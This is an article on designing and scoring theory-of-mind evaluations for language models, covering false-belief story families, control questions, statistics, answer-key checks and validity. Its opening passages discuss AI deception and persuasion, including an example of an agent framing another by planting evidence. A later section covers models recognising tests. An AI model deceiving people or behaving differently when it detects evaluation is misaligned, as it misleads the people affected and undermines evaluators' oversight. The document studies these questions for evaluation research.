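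That ability matters for safety because deceiving someone means giving them a false belief or helping to maintain one. Slater and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that frames another agent for its own misconduct by making misleading evidence easy to find and suppressing other evidence. The same skill has harmless uses, such as drawing a user's attention to a flight delay. Their test measures whether a model can produce a false belief when told to, not whether it would try to deceive anyone unprompted. The characters also went wherever the model sent them, which real people might not do.

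All the models produced true beliefs more easily than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign. This is only mildly reassuring, because the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

A model may also be able to influence people without understanding them well. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3 try to persuade a target to choose a specific one of three policy proposals. The target initially preferred a different proposal and lacked some facts. Revealing two particular facts would change the target's mind, but revealing everything would lead the target to choose the third proposal. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest the persuader had to ask.

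| Target | o3, views hidden | People, views hidden | o3, views shown | People, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People acting on assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People acting on their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the target was the program and its views were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. But when the target was a person, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders. When human targets had assigned values and hidden views, o3 persuaded them in 51 per cent of games, although the same messages would have persuaded the program in 2 per cent.

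Moore and colleagues suggest that human targets often volunteered what they wanted to know, and may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. Few games had human targets, and the 94 per cent comes from only 18 games. Still, a low score on a theory of mind test doesn't mean that a model is a poor persuader.

### How much of this is planning and memory

One objection to all these tests is that they measure more than theory of mind. To persuade the program, o3 had to ask the right questions, remember the answers and plan what to reveal. Moore and colleagues accept that its failure could reflect limits in planning or memory. Hu and colleagues argue that harder tests generally tend to add such demands, and recommend control conditions to measure them.

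The reply fits some of the results. Llama-3 70B's losses when it already knew its partner's next move can't be due to a failure to predict the partner. The reply also applies to successes, since GPT-5's lead over people in rock-paper-scissors may partly reflect its written record of earlier rounds. It is less convincing for *SimpleToM*, where GPT-5 did far worse at predicting what characters would do than at saying what they knew, even though the stories are two sentences long and the model has nothing to plan.

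Whether these extra demands are a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. Using theory of mind in real life nearly always takes some memory and planning, so a test should measure them together if it is meant to predict how an AI agent will behave, but separate them if it is meant to explain why the agent fails. A suitable control for the persuasion game would replace the target with a machine whose hidden settings the player has to discover and then use. If o3 failed at that too, the problem would probably be planning or memory, while success would suggest that it has trouble reasoning about minds.

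## Designing a battery that measures each capacity separately

A battery can report six scores and still measure one ability six times, or measure only how well a model exploits predictable stories. Careful item writing reduces the second risk, and a comparison of correlations can reveal the first. The same procedure works for all six capacities:

1. State in one sentence the inference that the capacity requires.
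2. List the shortcuts that would give the same answers.
3. Write item families in which every shortcut fails on at least one variant.
4. Add control questions of equal length.
5. Check the answer key with people.
6. Fix the scoring rules before testing any model.

### One family, step by step

For false belief, the inference is that people act on the latest information that has reached them. Suppose Rosa has a meeting in the blue room. The organiser moves it to the green room and sends everyone a message. The question is which room Rosa will go to, and there are four versions:

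- Her phone is charged, and she reads the message. She will go to the green room.
- Her phone is charged, but she doesn't open the message. She will go to the blue room.
- Her phone is dead, but a colleague tells her about the move. She will go to the green room.
- Her phone is dead, and nobody tells her. She will go to the blue room.

Swapping the two rooms gives four more versions, for eight in all. The two middle versions are needed because a model could learn that a dead phone usually means an uninformed person. With only the first and last versions, a model using that rule would appear to understand belief.

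| Strategy | Variants right | Does it pass the family? |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what Rosa has heard | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| Name the room where the meeting now is | 4 of 8 | No |
| Name the original room | 4 of 8 | No |
| Go by whether her phone works | 4 of 8 | No |
| Always answer "the blue room" | 4 of 8 | No |
| Guess | 4 of 8 on average | Once in 256 tries |

A model passes the family only if it gets all eight variants right. This rule is good at exposing a consistent gap. A model that always overlooks the colleague gets six of the eight variants right in every family, so its average accuracy is 75 per cent but it passes no families. However, random slips also lower the pass rate sharply. A model whose errors are independent has to get about 96.5 per cent of the variants right to pass 75 per cent of the families. Average accuracy and the share of families passed are therefore both worth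 reporting. To keep the capacities comparable, each should have the same number of variants and options.

All versions should mention both rooms, so that a model can't succeed by copying the only room in the text. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that a small model that couldn't track second-order beliefs scored 94 per cent when the text contained only one possible answer, but 28 per cent when it contained two.

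The story also shouldn't state outright that Rosa "doesn't know about the move". *Does GPT-4 Have Theory of Mind Capabilities?*, from the research institute Ai2, criticises many story tests for giveaways like this. Ai2 built its FANToM benchmark from conversations that characters leave and rejoin, so a model has to work out who heard what. But the text is much longer, so it also tests memory.

A written story also draws attention to whatever it mentions. Hu and colleagues give the example of a story that mentions Sam can't smell or taste what is in a bag. Nobody watching the scene would think about this, but a reader may take it as a hint that Sam will rely on the label. For the same reason, all versions of Rosa's story should mention her phone and be about the same length.

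### Control questions

The question "Where is the meeting now?" checks whether the model has followed the story, but answering it takes fewer steps than working out where Rosa will go. A closer control adds a corridor screen that lists meetings. In matching versions, the screen updates itself, freezes, is offline until someone corrects it by hand, or is offline and stays wrong. "Which room does the screen show?" has as many words as "Which room will Rosa go to?" and requires the same tracking of information, but it doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind.

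As with the copied address lists, failing only the question about Rosa would suggest a problem with beliefs in particular. Comprehension and belief scores can diverge. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after the training that follows basic text prediction. Comprehension improved, with consistently higher scores on true-belief stories, but scores on the other tasks didn't necessarily improve.

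Capacities that contain other capacities need an extra question for each part. A test of irony, for example, should also ask what the speaker believes. Researchers should ask these questions in separate sessions so that one question doesn't affect the answer to another, as happened in the Director Task. These controls at least double the number of answers to collect.

### How much a score can tell

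Suppose a battery has 40 false-belief families and a model passes 30, which is 75 per cent. The 40 families are a sample of all those the researchers could have written, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different score. For a proportion p of n families, a standard formula for the 95 per cent confidence interval, with z = 1.96, is:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

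If a model passes 30 of 40 families, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its pass rate runs from about 60 to 86 per cent. A model that passes 25 may therefore be equally good.

The right value for n is 40, even though the model has answered 320 questions, because the eight variants of a story tend to be easy or hard together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such groups made the standard errors on three benchmarks between 1.1 and 3 times as large.

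Asking the same questions again helps only up to a point. If a model takes each of n families K times, the variance of its average score is:

variance = (variance between families + variance within a family / K) / n

Scores vary between families because some stories are harder for the model than others, and within a family because the model can pass it in one run and fail it in the next. Repeating the runs reduces only the variance within families. In an illustration by Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across items, which makes the variance 1/12 between items and 1/6 within them.

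| Design | Family attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 families, once each | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 families, 4 times each | 160 | 5.6 points |
| 40 families, any number of times | No limit | Never below 4.6 points |
| 160 families, once each | 160 | 4.0 points |

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to avoid repeated runs. If a model would answer one question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, at temperature 0 it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This removes the variation between runs but increases the differences between questions.

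To compare two models, researchers should give them the same families and look at which ones only one model passes. Suppose one model passes 30 of the 40 families and the other passes 24, with seven passed only by the first and one only by the second. The standard error of the 15-point difference is then about 7 points, but ignoring the pairing would make it about 10. *evalci* (2026) presents free software for such calculations and warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

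These intervals don't account for the error introduced by a narrow choice of stories. If one person writes 40 families about moved meetings, the result is weak evidence about performance on stories about surprise parties or misread labels. The plots and the ways characters find things out both need to vary. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side of 75 per cent would take about 290 families, or 2,300 stories.

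### Errors in the answer key

Scoring by family magnifies errors in the answer key, because one wrong entry makes a model that answered correctly fail the whole family. If the key is wrong for 2 per cent of stories, scattered at random, a perfect model will pass only about 85 per cent of eight-story families (0.98 to the power of 8).

Bad questions are common even in well-known benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen of them. They removed 193 of the 750 reading-comprehension questions, largely because those questions had too many acceptable answers to list. Errors also occur in tests that use short stories. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, print a sample story in which Neila moves a towel from a closet to a cabinet while Juanita is out. The answers printed beside it are wrong for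 all four questions about beliefs, including that Juanita will look in the cabinet. Their marking instructions have the right answers, so the error probably affected only the printed example.

Vendrow and colleagues found errors with little effort by giving each question to several models and inspecting every question that at least one model got wrong. This method misses questions where all the models give the same wrong answer as the answer key. This is a serious problem for theory of mind tests because a story's writer and the models may all follow the same familiar script.

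People therefore need to answer every version. Suppose 20 people read each one, and the researchers keep it only if at least 18 choose the answer in the key. If readers were evenly split, a version would pass about once in 5,000 times. Each person should see only one version from a family, because seeing two would draw attention to the difference between them. A person can then answer 40 questions, one per family, and the check takes 160 people for each capacity.

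The human baseline should come from a different group than the one used to check the answer key, because removing the stories on which that group disagreed with the key inflates its score on the rest. People who see only one version per family also have no family score, so the fair way to compare them with a model is by the percentage of individual versions each gets right. A smaller group could take all eight versions several weeks apart, but many would drop out or remember the story.

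Before seeing any results, researchers should write down the scoring rules, the model settings, the number of runs and the grounds for excluding a person or model. The scoring rules should cover awkward replies, such as naming both rooms or objecting that there is too little information. If researchers make these choices after seeing the results, they can easily favor the more interesting result without meaning to.

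### Showing that two tests measure different things

Even with good items, the false-belief score and the irony score may reflect the same capacity. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes how to check this by measuring each trait with at least two methods and comparing the correlations. Tests of the same trait in different formats should correlate strongly, and more strongly than tests of different traits in the same format.

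Test format can greatly affect a model's score. Ma and colleagues put the same stories to three OpenAI models in six formats. On stories about mislabelled containers, a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023 scored 95 per cent with multiple choice but 37 per cent with short written answers. In the two freer formats, most of its errors were refusals to infer anything beyond the text. Researchers who tested false belief by multiple choice and irony by written answers could easily mistake such refusals for poor understanding of irony.

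Testing both capacities in both formats gives four tests and six correlations between them. The invented figures below show three patterns that might appear across a group of models.

| Pair of tests | Separate capacities | Mostly format | Mostly general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: choice and free response | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Irony: choice and free response | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
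| Multiple choice: false belief and irony | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Free response: false belief and irony | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| False belief by choice, irony by free response | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| False belief by free response, irony by choice | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Only the first pattern supports reporting two separate scores. Separate capacities can still correlate, since understanding irony involves judging what the speaker believes. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should start from a theory of how capabilities relate, then check it against the scores. For this battery, the theory might predict that irony correlates more strongly with second-order belief than with level-2 perspective-taking.

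Existing benchmarks often fail this kind of check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge tests as they did with each other. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. These were not theory of mind tests, but theory of mind tests are open to the same problem.

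### When stronger models do better at everything

The third pattern in the table is the most likely. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores on 19 varied tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them. Controlling for model size lowered it only to 0.48. A single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Kosinski's correlation of 0.98 across models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 has the same problem.

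One remedy is to remove general ability statistically. If g is a score for general ability, the correlation between tests x and y with g held constant is:

r(x, y, holding g constant) = (r(x, y) − r(x, g) × r(y, g)) / √((1 − r(x, g)²) × (1 − r(y, g)²))

Suppose false-belief and irony scores correlate at 0.80, two false-belief tests correlate at 0.88, and every test correlates at 0.85 with general ability (g). Controlling for g lowers the correlation between false belief and irony to 0.28, and the correlation between the two false-belief tests to 0.57. The difference between these correlations, only 0.08 in the raw scores, grows to 0.29.

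The result depends on how g is estimated. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation across all the benchmarks. In a battery of only theory of mind tests, that component could include theory of mind itself, so it would be safer to estimate g from other tests, such as mathematics and coding. Even then, if reasoning about minds depends on general reasoning, the correction would also remove part of the capacity being measured.

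Estimating correlations across models also requires many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, and with 53 the interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.68. Versions of the same model aren't independent, so Desai and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole model families. Low test reliability also weakens the observed correlations.

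An experiment would give stronger evidence than any correlation. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on false-belief stories and another on ironic remarks. If each copy improved in both formats on the capacity it was trained on, but not on the other capacity, general ability couldn't explain the result. This resembles the search for patients with opposite patterns of impairment, but has the advantage that researchers can create the difference themselves. However, the experiment takes computing time and requires a model whose weights are available.

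### Marking free responses

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but include the correct answer among the options, whereas free responses have to be judged individually. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the other models' answers as well as its own. Its marks matched human marks on all the short answers, and on 96 per cent of the longer completions for one kind of story and 91 per cent for the other.

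Those figures are less reassuring under family scoring. If each mark is right 96 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all eight marks in a family will be right only about 72 per cent of the time. A model marker may also make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers or its own style. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between tests marked by a language model and all others, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings. Using one model to mark both irony and false belief could therefore make the two capacities look more alike than they are.

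A reasonable compromise is for people to mark a random sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did something similar for personality traits, with people rating 300 of the 2,500 responses. It used their ratings as the main standard because model markers might share biases with the models under test. People should also mark every answer that decides whether a model passes a family, which costs more but removes the errors that would change the result.

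### Fresh stories and written reasoning

New stories, with new plots as well as new names, protect against contamination only until a model trains on them. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models, because their weights don't change after release. However, this excludes the leading closed models.

Another option is to write 80 families, use 40 now and keep 40 back. If an updated model improves much more on the used half than on the unused half, contamination is a likely reason. The extra families double the work of writing and checking, and outsiders can't find errors in an answer key they can't see. Publishing the writing rules and a few sample families would help, as would letting an independent reviewer inspect the rest.

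Researchers also have to decide whether to let models reason in writing before they answer. de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models cope better with changes in wording, so a test without reasoning may understate what a model can do in ordinary use. Turning reasoning off shows what the model works out without intermediate steps. With open models, it also lets researchers read off the probability of each answer instead of repeating the question. Running both conditions doubles the number of answers, and some models will not finish reasoning unless the length limit is generous.

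### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so watching for mentions of being tested isn't enough.

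A vignette followed by a question about where someone will look is obviously a test. This may matter little when the question has a right answer and the model has no reason to hide that it knows the answer. The more likely problem is that the model recognises a false-belief story and assumes the character must be mistaken. The versions where Rosa hears the news would reveal this. Recognising the test matters much more when it measures a model's own choices, such as whether it would deceive someone.

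Researchers can make a test less obvious by building the inference into an ordinary request. For example, they could ask the model to write Rosa a short reminder about the meeting and check whether it points out the change of room when she hasn't heard about it. This is closer to real use but harder to score, because a careful assistant might sensibly mention the new room in every version, which would not show what the model thinks Rosa knows.

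Researchers can also measure how recognisable their items are by showing the finished conversations to the same model in a new session. Li and colleagues found that a question that elicits this recognition from one model can do little better than chance with another, so several wordings are worth trying. The real conversations used for comparison should come from the same model or a closely related one, because which model wrote them accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

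### What the full design would cost

Six capacities with 40 families each come to 1,920 stories. With one test question and one control question per story, two answer formats, reasoning on and off, and four runs, each model gives 61,440 answers. Marking the answers and checking the test questions are harder than running the models. Half of the answers are free responses that a person or a program has to mark, and checking the test questions takes 38,400 human answers, from 960 people if each gives 40.

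Researchers learn more from a new family than from another run of an old one, but a new family needs a writer and 160 human answers, while another run needs only computer time. A team with little money would therefore do better to keep the 40 families and the human check, repeat the runs, and use free response only for the pairs of capacities it most wants to tell apart.
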